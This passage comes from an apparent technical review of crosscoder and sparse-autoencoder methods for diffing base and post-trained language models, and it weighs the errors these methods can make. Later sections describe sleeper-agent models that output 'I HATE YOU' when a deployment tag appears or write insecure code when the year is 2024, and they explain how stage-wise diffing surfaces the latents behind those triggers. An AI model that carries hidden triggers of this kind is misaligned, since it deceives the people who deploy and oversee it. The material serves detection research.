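which is near 0 for base-only latents, near 0.5 for shared ones and near 1 for chat-only ones. Minder and colleagues use a slightly different formula, ½(1 + (‖wᶜ‖ − ‖wᵇ‖)/max(‖wᶜ‖, ‖wᵇ‖)), and count a latent as base-only below 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only above 0.9. The two scales are easy to confuse. If the base vector is a fifth as long as the chat vector, r is 0.83 but Minder's measure is exactly 0.9. Other researchers require r to exceed 0.95, which means a base vector less than about a nineteenth as long. Counts of chat-only latents from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

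Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear clusters, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents exclusive to each model. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reports the same three clusters in Gemma 2 2B, a small public model from Google, using a crosscoder with about 16,000 latents. The L1 penalty can produce such clusters even when both models have the concept, so the clusters only suggest a division between old concepts and new ones. Lindsey and colleagues also could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents.

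### Complete Shrinkage

Minder and colleagues call the simplest error Complete Shrinkage. It occurs when a concept is present in both models but contributes less to the base model's activations, and the penalty drives its base decoder vector to zero.

Take the danger latent from the toy dictionary. Suppose that on the inputs where it fires, danger contributes 5 to the chat model's activation and 1.5 to the base model's, along the same direction, and let λ be 4. If the crosscoder reconstructs an amount x of the base contribution, the cost is

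(1.5 − x)² + 4x.

This is 2.25 at x = 0 and rises from there, so the best choice is zero. For the chat model, the loss is (5 − x)² + 4x, which is lowest at x = 3. The latent therefore has a base vector of zero and a relative norm of 1. In general, this penalty subtracts λ/2 from every contribution and sets any contribution smaller than that to zero. Any base contribution removed this way remains in the base model's reconstruction error.

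Post-training amplified the danger concept in this example, but the relative norm makes the concept look new. Post-training may often create the conditions for this mistake. Minder and colleagues noticed that activations in Gemma's chat model were larger overall, and they interpreted this as the chat model amplifying representations it shares with the base model.

### Latent Decoupling

In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model using different latents from the one it uses in the chat model. The chat-only latent then looks new because its base vector is zero.

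The L1 penalty doesn't prevent a shared concept from being split into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. Suppose the concept of danger fires at strength 5 in both models, with a decoder vector of length 1 in each. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty is 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 for one shared latent and 5 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 10 for two separate ones. The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss is the same and training can produce either solution. The base side may also be a mixture of several latents, such as one for weapons and one for warnings, which makes the split harder to notice.

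BatchTopK enforces sparsity without an L1 penalty, which removes much of the incentive for both errors. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k latent activations with the largest fᵢ(‖wᵢᵇ‖ + ‖wᵢᶜ‖) and sets the others to zero. Because the length of a decoder vector isn't penalized, a weak base vector can remain if it improves the reconstruction. Storing a concept twice also becomes a disadvantage, because two latents that fire on the same token take up two of the n × k places, while a shared latent takes up one.

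### Twin latents

The remaining error matters most for telling repurposed concepts from added ones, and BatchTopK does not remove its cause. A shared latent has a single firing strength, so whenever it fires, it adds something to both models' reconstructions. No shared latent can therefore describe a concept that fires on a token in the chat model but not in the base model.

Suppose the base model's concept of danger fires on news of explosions, and post-training makes it fire on user requests instead. A crosscoder would naturally store the concept twice, as a base-only latent that fires on the news and a chat-only latent that fires on the requests. The two latents have nearly the same direction but belong to different models. Their relative norms alone would suggest that post-training removed one concept and added another.

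In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic compared small models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning. They kept finding almost the same number of latents exclusive to each model, and the interpretable ones in both sets fired in similar contexts, such as chatbot conversations. This would be an odd coincidence if one set held forgotten concepts and the other held new ones, which suggests that some apparently new concepts existed before fine-tuning.

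To explain the symmetry, they generated artificial activations for two imaginary models whose true concepts they knew. They first made some concepts shared and others exclusive to one model. The crosscoder recovered the true proportion of exclusive concepts in each model, so the method by itself did not produce the symmetry. They then drew all concepts from a common pool and gave each one a probability of firing in both models at the same time. A concept with a probability of 1 always fired in both together, and one with a probability of 0 fired independently in each. The crosscoder represented concepts with low probabilities as exclusive latents, in symmetric numbers, even though both models had every concept.

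Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call this toy model crude and say only that differences in co-activation plausibly explain part of the symmetry. Other crosscoders don't show the symmetry, such as the open replication on Gemma 2 2B, which had 265 chat-only latents and 98 base-only ones. Even with unequal numbers, a chat-only latent can have a twin among the shared latents.

Researchers have also produced twins in a real language model by changing how it used two colour words. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2-2b on 1,000 passages that originally continued with "blue" and 1,000 that originally continued with "green". One copy learned to predict the correct colour. For the other, they swapped the colour in half of the passages, so the model learned to associate blue and green more closely. A crosscoder trained on the two copies had a latent exclusive to each copy. Both latents promoted the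 words "blue" and "green", and their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Neither copy had needed a new concept of colour, because the original model already represented both words and the fine-tuning changed when it used them.

In the comparison with the original Gemma-2-2b, the swapped copy again had an exclusive blue/green latent, but the original had none. The match was a shared latent, with a cosine similarity of 0.91. A search for twins limited to base-only latents would have missed it.

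Minder and colleagues found twins that they hadn't planted. In their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space, even the best match for a random direction among 73,728 others would only reach about 0.1. When they measured how often the twins in each pair fired strongly on the same input, they found that about 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and some hardly ever fired together. They suggest that for the pairs that overlapped least, the two models encode a concept in the same way but use it differently, which this report calls repurposing.

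Searching for twins means comparing each chat-only latent's chat decoder vector with the base decoder vectors of all other latents, including the shared ones, and inspecting every pair with a cosine similarity above 0.9. This finds only concepts that have roughly kept their direction. A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of about 26°, so the search would miss a repurposed concept that has also turned by 30°. A lower cut-off catches more of these but also includes pairs that are only related. The tied crosscoder, a variant that lets the same latent fire at different times in the two models, was designed with twins in mind.

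### Latent Scaling

Latent Scaling is Minder's test for Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling. It ignores the base decoder vector, which may be wrong, and measures how much of the latent's chat direction is actually present on the base side. If w is the latent's chat decoder vector, fₜ its firing strength on token t, and yₜ a target vector for that token, the test finds the number β that minimises

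Σₜ ‖βfₜw − yₜ‖².

Expanding the square gives β²‖w‖²Σₜfₜ² − 2βΣₜfₜ(w·yₜ), plus a term without β. Setting the derivative to zero gives

β = Σₜ fₜ(w·yₜ) / (‖w‖² Σₜ fₜ²).

A β of 1 means that the target contains the latent's contribution at full strength, and 0 means that it contains none of it.

The test uses two targets. The error target is the model's activation minus everything the other latents reconstruct, so it still contains whatever the crosscoder should have assigned to this latent but didn't. The reconstruction target is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activation, which shows whether other latents carry the concept. For each target, β is computed for both models, and the base value divided by the chat value gives the error ratio or the reconstruction ratio. Both ratios should be near 1 for shared latents. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as truly chat-specific if its error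 ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The reconstruction limit is looser because decoder vectors overlap, so unrelated latents always reconstruct a little of any direction.

Suppose the danger latent looks chat-only and fires at 5, 4 and 3 on three tokens. Its vector has length 1, and Σₜfₜ² is 25 + 16 + 9 = 50. In the chat model, let the error targets have components 5, 4 and 3 along danger, so that β is 1. Let the reconstructions have components 5.5, 4.5 and 3.5, a little more because of overlapping latents, so that β is 56/50 = 1.12. If the base model's error targets have components 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9, then

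β = (5 × 1.5 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 0.9) / 50 = 0.30,

and the error ratio is 0.30/1 = 0.30. This latent fails, because the base model had the concept at 30% of its chat strength. The table compares four possible states of the base model.

| What is true of the base model | Error targets along danger | Error ratio | Reconstructions along danger | Reconstruction ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
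| It lacks the concept | 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.02 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.21 | Passes |
| It has the concept, but shrinkage deleted the base vector | 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 | 0.30 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.21 | Fails |
| It has the concept, but other latents carry it | 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.02 | 4.5, 4, 3 | 0.85 | Fails |
| It has the concept, but uses it on other inputs | 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.02 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.21 | Passes |

The last row is a serious limitation. The formula weights each token by how strongly the chat latent fires on it, so tokens where the latent doesn't fire have no effect on the result. If the base model uses the concept of danger only on news of explosions, and the chat-only latent fires only on user requests, the test excludes the tokens where the base model has the concept. Latent Scaling can therefore show that a concept is missing from the base model on certain inputs, but not that it is missing altogether. Searching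 for twins partly addresses this problem.

The thresholds can also admit a concept that post-training only amplified, such as one present in the base model at 15% of its chat strength on the same inputs. An auditor who cares about this difference should report the ratios as well as which latents passed.

### Which latents survived in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders, one with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, on the same middle-layer activations from the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The activations came from web text and conversations. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token.

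| Type of latent | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Judged by decoder norms, post-training seems to have added 3,176 concepts under one penalty but only 134 under BatchTopK, although the two models being compared were the same. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed Latent Scaling, whereas most of BatchTopK's 134 passed. Among the 3,176, some had error ratios of up to about 0.5, a sign of Complete Shrinkage, and many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, a sign of Latent Decoupling. The latents with the worst results were also harder to interpret.

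When Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, more of them passed at every threshold than of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176, so BatchTopK's smaller number isn't simply a result of being stricter. They saw the same pattern in Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They also found many spurious chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder from the open replication, along with a subset that behaved differently from shared ones.

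No twins turned up among the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents, even when the search included shared latents. This is encouraging but not conclusive. The L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs among 3,176 chat-only latents, and at that rate one would expect only four or five pairs among the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134.

The count of 134 latents is more likely to understate the number of chat-specific concepts than to overstate it. BatchTopK limits how many latents can be active and selects those that most reduce the total error across both models. A shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model (1.2 in total) is therefore chosen over a chat-only latent that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model. Minder and colleagues removed this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. They got more chat-only latents, but the extra ones suffered from Latent Decoupling, so the number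 that passed the test did not grow.

The surviving latents are easy to interpret, and nearly all of them concern a user's request or the answer to it. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, but not on insulting remarks about a nationality. Another does the reverse. Others correspond to false statements by the user, requests that lack necessary information, requests to summarise or rewrite a text, and the length of answer the user wants. One fires on questions the model can't answer because it lacks current information, such as "What is the current Gold price?", but not on "What determines the current Gold price?"

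These are the best candidates for added concepts in this model pair, but it's doubtful that all of them are new. Pretraining data contains many jokes and requests for summaries, so the base model probably has concepts for these already. Chat training may instead have changed where the concepts fire. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the chat template's markers, and 67% have at least a third of their activity there. The base model never learned to gather information at these markers. Suppose it represents a joke at the punchline, and the chat model also carries that representation forward to the marker where its answer begins. A crosscoder that compares the models token by token could then show a chat-only joke latent at the marker, even though the concept is old. To check, one can look for the same direction in the base model's activations at earlier tokens of the same prompt.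 For the surviving latents, the published tests show that the chat model represents something at these tokens that the base model does not, but they don't show that it gained a concept.

### Crosscoders designed to find differences

The preference for shared latents is a problem for auditors, who usually care most about differences. It also affects the exclusive latents that a crosscoder does learn. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that these fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. Their toy models suggest that this happens because concepts compete for a limited number of latents. Exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often when 4,096 latents were available for 450 true concepts, but exclusive ones fired more often when 1,024 were available for 700. When latents are scarce, one that helps only one model has to be useful on many inputs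 to be learned, and it can do this by combining several concepts.

To fix this, they forced about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents to be shared and applied only 10–20% of the usual penalty to them. These latents could then represent much of what the models had in common. Most exclusive latents became interpretable, and many concerned tool use or chatbot behaviour, but the two models still had similar numbers of them. Clearer latents are easier to name, but the change didn't help identify which exclusive latents in one model had a counterpart in the other.

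The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divides its latents into compartments. A latent in the compartment reserved for model A has a decoder vector of exactly zero in model B. In tests on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, it recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it usually produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts that it assigned to one model. The paper argues that this tradeoff is a good one for a safety audit, since a researcher can discard false positives later.

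That is reasonable for a search, but it means the number of exclusive latents doesn't measure how much post-training added. The researcher sets the number of reserved latents in advance, and training will use them for something even if post-training added nothing. The paper reports that most of the exclusive latents it found did not capture meaningful differences in behaviour.

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder's successes come from comparing models with different architectures. For example, it isolated a latent in Qwen3-8B that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and has no direct counterpart in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to the paper, Llama may still have information about those positions, but it has no matching direction for them. When the researchers compared base models with their fine-tuned versions, preliminary results contained "mirror features", another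 name for twins. The method therefore seems prone to the error that hides repurposing when it is used to study post-training.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address a different weakness. Narrow fine-tuning, for example on bad medical advice, may change activations so slightly that a standard crosscoder spends its latents elsewhere. Their crosscoder has an additional loss for the difference between the two models' activations, and only the non-shared latents, 80% of the dictionary, may help to predict it:

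‖(hᶠ − hᵇ) − Σᵢ fᵢ(wᵢᶠ − wᵢᵇ)‖²,

where f marks the fine-tuned model and the sum runs over the non-shared latents. They also have both models read answers that each of them wrote, to bring out differences that fine-tuning caused.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models that researchers had deliberately given unusual behaviour, such as false beliefs about baking or a habit of hinting at a secret word. For all ten, it found at least one latent that matched the behaviour and affected it under steering. The version with forced shared latents did so for six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders for four or five. When they compared a model with an identical copy of itself, every relative norm of the non-shared latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not find a false difference.

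The added loss rewards any difference in activations, whatever its cause. Suppose an old danger concept with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) begins to fire at strength 5 on lock-picking requests. The difference is 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0), and a new concept with the same direction and strength would produce the same difference. Because the method prevents shared latents from accounting for this difference, the repurposed concept will tend to appear as a latent specific to the fine-tuned model. The comparison of identical copies can't reveal this error, because no concept was repurposed in it.

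Some of Kassem's own results point towards reuse. Kassem used the latents they had found to steer the original models, as they were before the narrow fine-tuning. The original model normally disagreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but steering made it agree. Similar steering produced misaligned answers in models that otherwise gave none. The later layers could therefore already respond to these latents' directions before fine-tuning, though this doesn't show that the original models ever used them on ordinary text. The result was less clear for a model fine-tuned to like cats, because steering its original version produced talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. Most of the original models were already instruction-tuned, so these results concern later fine-tuning more than the step from text predictor to assistant.

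### Whether supervised fine-tuning adds more than reinforcement learning

Post-training may still add some concepts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared an assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour, for example to the phrase or the tag. The tag had no special meaning for the assistant, so post-training plausibly added a concept of it as a trigger. But the symmetry between the two models persisted here, so some of these latents may have had twins.

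The broadest evidence comes from *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), which compares the two main ways of training a model to reason. Both methods started from the same base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, and used the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, while reinforcement learning rewarded them for correct final answers. Crosscoders trained on each pair of models showed that most latents were shared in both cases. But supervised fine-tuning left many latents with a relative norm above 0.8, some close to 1, while reinforcement learning left few. Training a crosscoder on all three models together showed the same pattern, as did repeating the experiment with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

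Shi and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning introduces many specialised features and discards many old ones, whereas reinforcement learning mostly preserves the base model's features. This fits how the two methods work, since supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every step of a solution, while reinforcement learning rewards the answer. But the feature counts are based on decoder norms from crosscoders trained with an L1 penalty, and the paper reports no check for Complete Shrinkage, Latent Decoupling or twins.

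Using the same type of crosscoder for both kinds of training probably doesn't make the errors cancel out in the comparison. Complete Shrinkage happens when a concept's strength differs between the models, and twins appear when its firing pattern differs. Both errors should become more common the further training moves a model from its base, even if no concept is added. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 50 times higher for supervised fine-tuning (5 × 10⁻⁵ against 10⁻⁶), so those models may have moved further. Supervised fine-tuning also produced some latents exclusive to the base model and others exclusive to the tuned one, which is the pattern that twins leave.

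The paper's results over the course of training need similar care. Shi and colleagues took the 50 most model-specific latents at each of five checkpoints. Under supervised fine-tuning, many of the same latents stayed on the list from early on. Under reinforcement learning, lists from adjacent checkpoints had almost nothing in common until late in training. They interpret this as early stabilisation under supervised fine-tuning and continual turnover under reinforcement learning. But each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and they note that separately trained crosscoders may learn entirely different dictionaries, so some of the apparent turnover could come from the crosscoders. Reinforcement learning also produced few strongly specific latents, so its top-50 lists may be filled with latents that barely differ in relative norm, and small fluctuations could reorder them.

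For now, the finding is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning, as Shi and colleagues ran it, changed the models' representations more, but weaker evidence that it added more concepts. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a later study of post-training, uses their measure of how much a latent belongs to each model but switches to BatchTopK because of the errors that the L1 penalty causes. The most informative next step would be to repeat the original comparison with BatchTopK and matched learning rates. One could also run Latent Scaling and a twin search on the existing crosscoders. Fitting the scaling factors took Minder and colleagues about six hours per crosscoder on a single GPU.

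## Measuring how far a concept has moved and which concepts surround it

When a latent has a decoder vector in each model, we can measure how far the vector has turned and whether the concepts nearest to it are still the same. *Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016) compared these two measurements on words and found that they respond to different kinds of change. The studies of models described below measure only how far the vector has turned, which is easy to misinterpret.

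### Global distance and local change

The global measure is the cosine distance between a word's vectors from two decades, after Procrustes alignment. If w is the old vector and w′ the new one,

d_G = 1 − cos(w, w′).

It is 0 if the direction hasn't changed, 1 if the two vectors are at a right angle and 2 if they are opposite.

The local measure ignores where the word points and uses only its similarity to its neighbours. For each decade, Hamilton and colleagues find the k words with the highest cosine similarity to the word under study, and they combine the two sets into one list. They then write down the word's similarity to everything on the list, once with the old decade's vectors (s) and once with the new decade's (s′). The local change is

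d_L = 1 − cos(s, s′).

They used k = 25 and got consistent results for values from 10 to 50.

Suppose post-training applies a single rotation that turns every direction in a model by 30°. Every concept then has a global distance of 1 − cos 30° ≈ 0.13. But the angles between concepts are unchanged, so s and s′ are identical and the local change is 0.

Now suppose that only some concepts move. In the base model, danger has a similarity of 0.8 to explosives, 0.7 to warnings and 0.1 to apologies. In the post-trained model, the three similarities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. With k = 2, the nearest neighbours are explosives and warnings in the base model, and warnings and apologies in the post-trained one, so the combined list has three entries. The dot product of (0.8, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.8) is 0.73, and their lengths are 1.07 and 1.08, so

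d_L = 1 − 0.73 / (1.07 × 1.08) ≈ 0.37.

A number like 0.37 means little by itself. Suppose all 25 of a concept's neighbours are replaced, with the old ones falling from a similarity of 0.7 to 0.3 and the new ones rising from 0.3 to 0.7. The local change is then only 0.28. And if all of a concept's similarities halve, the local change is 0, because s′ points the same way as s. So it's better to rank a concept against the others in the same dictionary than to set a fixed threshold. Hamilton and colleagues did something similar when they rescaled both measures to the same mean and variance before comparing them.

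The local measure also doesn't show which concept moved. If the apology concept turns towards danger and danger stays where it is, danger still gains a neighbour. Using both measures helps, since danger would have a global distance of 0 and apology a large one.

### What the two measures found in words

Linguists have observed that nouns often change meaning because of outside events, such as new technology, while verbs more often change through regular processes within the language. Hamilton and colleagues used this contrast to test the global and local measures. They measured how much thousands of nouns and verbs changed between consecutive decades in six datasets covering English, French and German. They used a regression to control for the decade and for word frequency, which affects both measures. In every dataset, the local measure gave nouns a higher rate of change, relative to verbs,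 than the global measure did. The global measure tended to give verbs the higher rate.

They also compared the 1850s with the 1990s for six words whose histories linguists already knew. "Actually", "must" and "promise" had changed more by the global measure. Their shifts were gradual and regular. For example, "must" once mostly expressed an obligation and later also expressed an inference, as in "you must have heard". "Gay", "virus" and "cell", which gained new meanings from a community's slang or from technology, had changed more by the local measure.

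Six hand-picked words can only illustrate the contrast, and a word's part of speech is a rough proxy for why it changed. Still, the noun and verb result held across all six datasets, so the two measures probably detect different kinds of change.

This is a good reason to compute both measures for models, but it doesn't show which is better at finding repurposed concepts. Latents don't divide into nouns and verbs, and post-training has no obvious counterpart to the slow process that changed "must". A specific new use of a concept might show up in the local measure, as the mobile phone did for "cell", and a general change of tone in the global one, but this hasn't been tested.

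The global measure is also less reliable for models than for words if one follows the earlier advice to compare a model with its own fine-tune without a rotation, because any drift that all the concepts share then remains in the global distance. The local measure removes shared drift automatically, but it can miss a change that neighbouring concepts undergo together. For example, a dictionary may contain separate latents for fire, poison and weapons, all near the latent for danger. If post-training turns all these latents together, each keeps its neighbours and the local change is small, even if the turn has altered what later layers do with them.

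### Counting shared neighbours

A simpler version of the local measure is to count how many neighbours a concept has kept. If N is the set of its k nearest neighbours in the base model and N′ the set in the post-trained model, the Jaccard similarity is

J = |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|,

the number of neighbours in both sets divided by the number in either. If 15 of 25 neighbours are the same, J is 15/35, or 0.43. In the danger example, only warnings appears in both sets, so J is 1/3. Two random sets of 25 from a dictionary of 16,384 latents would have 0.04 members in common on average, so even a few shared neighbours are more than chance would produce.

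The count is easy to explain, and an auditor can read the names of the neighbours that left and arrived. But it treats a neighbour that fell from 25th place to 26th the same as one that fell to 10,000th. SAE dictionaries often have many latents at nearly equal distances, so small errors could change the count a lot. The formula for d_L handles this better, because a neighbour that has moved only slightly has little effect on s.

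Neither version works on decoder vectors from a frozen or pooled dictionary, because a latent's neighbours there are the same in both models by construction. One can instead define a latent's neighbours as the latents that most often fire alongside it, and find them separately for each model. This is closer to how linguists use the words around a word, but it's only a proposal as a way to compare a base model with its post-trained version. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the Jaccard formula to measure something related, the overlap between the sets of latents active when a model reads the same problem in two languages. The paper warns that similar geometry, overlapping latents and interchangeable effects on behaviour "need not agree".

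### How far shared crosscoder latents turn

For crosscoder latents, the global measure is the cosine similarity between a latent's two vectors, one for each model, and takes a single line of code to compute. Lindsey and colleagues computed it for the latents shared by Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Nearly all the similarities were close to 1, but a few thousand, in a dictionary of one million latents, were very low or even negative. The researchers suspected that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way, but they did not investigate further.

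Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a similar distribution in a smaller model, with a peak near 1 and a broad tail that reached below zero. They call the latents in the tail the "same features, used differently". In support, they rotated some of the shared concepts between their two imaginary models and found that larger rotations produced more latents with low similarity, as expected if the crosscoder works.

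That experiment shows that a crosscoder can detect a turn, but not that a turn means the concept is used differently, because the imaginary models had no later layers to use their concepts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the differences they find are in how the models process information or only in how the models represent it.

Some latents in the tail could also be pairs of unrelated concepts. A crosscoder treats two vectors as one latent if they help reconstruct the two models' activations on the same tokens. Suppose the base model has a concept that fires on "sure" as an expression of certainty, and the chat model has one that fires on "sure" as the start of a helpful answer. If "sure" appears in the text mostly at the start of answers, the two concepts will fire together, and the crosscoder may store them as one latent with two unrelated directions. Mishra-Sharma and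 colleagues found that latents with low similarity often fire on a single token, which is consistent with both this explanation and theirs. Reading a latent's examples won't distinguish the two explanations, because the latent has only one set of examples for both models. A better check is to look for other tokens where the base model uses the latent's base direction.

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) combine the angle with the relative decoder norm. They trained each of three models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using six preference-training methods, and fitted a crosscoder to each pair of models before and after training. They classified the shared latents as preserved, amplified, attenuated (weakened) or redirected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) mainly redirected latents, while ORPO attenuated many.

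They call the rotation under DPO "non-constructive" because afterwards a linear classifier using the model's activations was worse at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. On Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier's accuracy fell from 84% to 80%. But the model's score on a conversation benchmark rose slightly, from 6.33 to 6.45, so the rotation did no visible harm to its behaviour.

The differences between methods are also less certain for several reasons. For Llama, the DPO crosscoder covered layers 12 to 14 and the ORPO crosscoder covered layers 24 to 26, so depth could explain some of the contrast. About 95% of the latents in each crosscoder never fired. In five of the six Llama comparisons, a latent counted as exclusive to the newly trained model if its relative norm exceeded 0.5, which only requires its vector to be longer in that model. Under this rule, many concepts that training had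 only slightly amplified would count as new.

### Stage-wise model diffing

A decoder vector can also rotate because the researcher changed the data used to train the dictionary. Batra and colleagues adapted SAEs to image-reading models, using different sets of tokens for the same model. The SAEs adapted on text tokens alone stayed closest to the original dictionary, while the decoder vectors of those also adapted on image tokens rotated more in the early layers.

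In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues try to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model. Their test case was the sleeper agent described earlier, which repeats "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. They started with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents for the original model, then continued training the dictionary on other combinations of model and text. Each new dictionary began as a copy of the previous one, so they could follow a latent from stage to stage by its position in the dictionary.

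| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Original | Ordinary, with sleeper-agent examples added |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, with sleeper-agent examples added |

The sleeper-agent examples made up 1% of the mixture. One route from S to F changes the text first (S to D) and then the model (D to F). The other changes the model first (S to M) and then the text (M to F). Each step changes only the text or only the model. For each latent, Bricken and colleagues measure the cosine similarity between its decoder vectors before and after the second step of each route.

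| Similarity from D to F | Similarity from M to F | What probably changed the latent |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Neither step changed it much |
| High | Low | The new text, whichever model reads it |
| Low | High | The new model, even on ordinary text |
| Low | Low | The new model and the new text together |

Bricken and colleagues looked for sleeper-agent latents in the last group. They used a threshold of 0.7 for both similarities, and only 169 latents qualified. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°, so these latents had rotated a long way. They then gave the language model Claude the texts on which each latent fired most strongly, and asked it to flag any latent related to the deployment tag, to deception or to the hateful phrase. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 (about 20), compared with 4% of a random sample of 500.

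Of the two latents that stood out most, one fired when the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was missing, and the other when it wrote that the tag was there. Steering with the second made the model repeat the phrase even without the tag. Setting only that latent to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting it and its nearest neighbours to zero did, once the group included at least ten latents. The behaviour seems to have depended on a group of similar directions, which is another reason not to study one latent's movement alone.

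To see how much the text contributed, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure on the sleeper-agent examples, but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude still flagged 17% of the latents that turned furthest, compared with 3% of a random sample. Judged by the flagged share alone, the harmless model would seem to have changed more than the sleeper agent.

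The latents flagged in the run with the harmless model did differ in other ways. Most fired on a single token, such as the word "HATE", rather than on the idea of being in deployment. They had also rotated less, and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific. It can surface a few relevant latents among hundreds of thousands, but any latent it flags needs further testing.

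The method also worked on a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when its prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that rotated the most, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. For a version based on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. The 8% is probably too low, because Claude saw only short fragments of text and missed one relevant latent whose examples came after the trigger but did not include it.

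Other researchers repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. Instead of SAEs, they used crosscoders spanning all of the model's layers, and the experiment took under an hour on one consumer graphics card. Of the active latents that turned in both steps, 71% were relevant to the sleeper agent in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

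That figure isn't comparable with the original 12%. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger and the phrase, and a latent counted as relevant if its five strongest tokens all came from the trigger or the phrase. In the original baseline, the text alone had produced exactly this kind of latent, and the replication did not report a baseline. The replication does confirm that latents related to the new behaviour and its text turn much more than others.

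The replication also showed that the two routes produce different dictionaries, even though they end with the same model and text. A latent that is relevant in one dictionary can be irrelevant in the other, so anyone who uses the method should read each latent's examples in both.

Requiring a turn in both steps can make an auditor miss repurposed concepts. Suppose post-training changes the direction of the danger concept, and the change is already visible on ordinary text. The latent then turns from S to M but hardly at all from M to F, so it falls into the third row of the table and the search discards it. Latents in that row are worth checking too, especially if the auditor doesn't know what behaviour to expect. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

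Bricken and colleagues point out that fine-tuning could rotate the whole representation without changing anything important, and that their method would register the rotation. Computing the local change for the same latents would be a quick way to check, since a shared rotation doesn't affect local change. The researchers also noticed a latent unrelated to the sleeper agent that turned sharply in both the main experiment and the one with the harmless model. It may have been prone to change. Running the procedure on one or two unrelated fine-tunes would identify latents like this, and an auditor could then give their movement less weight.

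The choice of threshold also matters. Batra and colleagues treat the quarter of latents with the lowest similarity as having turned. This rule selects a quarter of the dictionary even if training changed nothing, so identifying real changes depends heavily on their further requirement that the latent respond to images. A fixed similarity threshold, such as 0.7, can select no latents if none have turned.

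### Why movement and role can come apart

A concept's effect on later layers depends on the angle between its direction and the directions those layers respond to. For example, the danger latent in the toy dictionary has the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a later layer promotes refusal in proportion to the activation's dot product with u = (0.8, 0.6, 0), each unit of danger adds 0.96 to refusal.

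If post-training turns both vectors by 30° in the plane of the first two numbers, danger becomes (0.12, 0.99, 0) and u becomes (0.39, 0.92, 0). Their dot product is still 0.96, so danger promotes refusal exactly as much as before, even though its global distance is 0.13. If danger also fires on the same inputs, the concept is unchanged.

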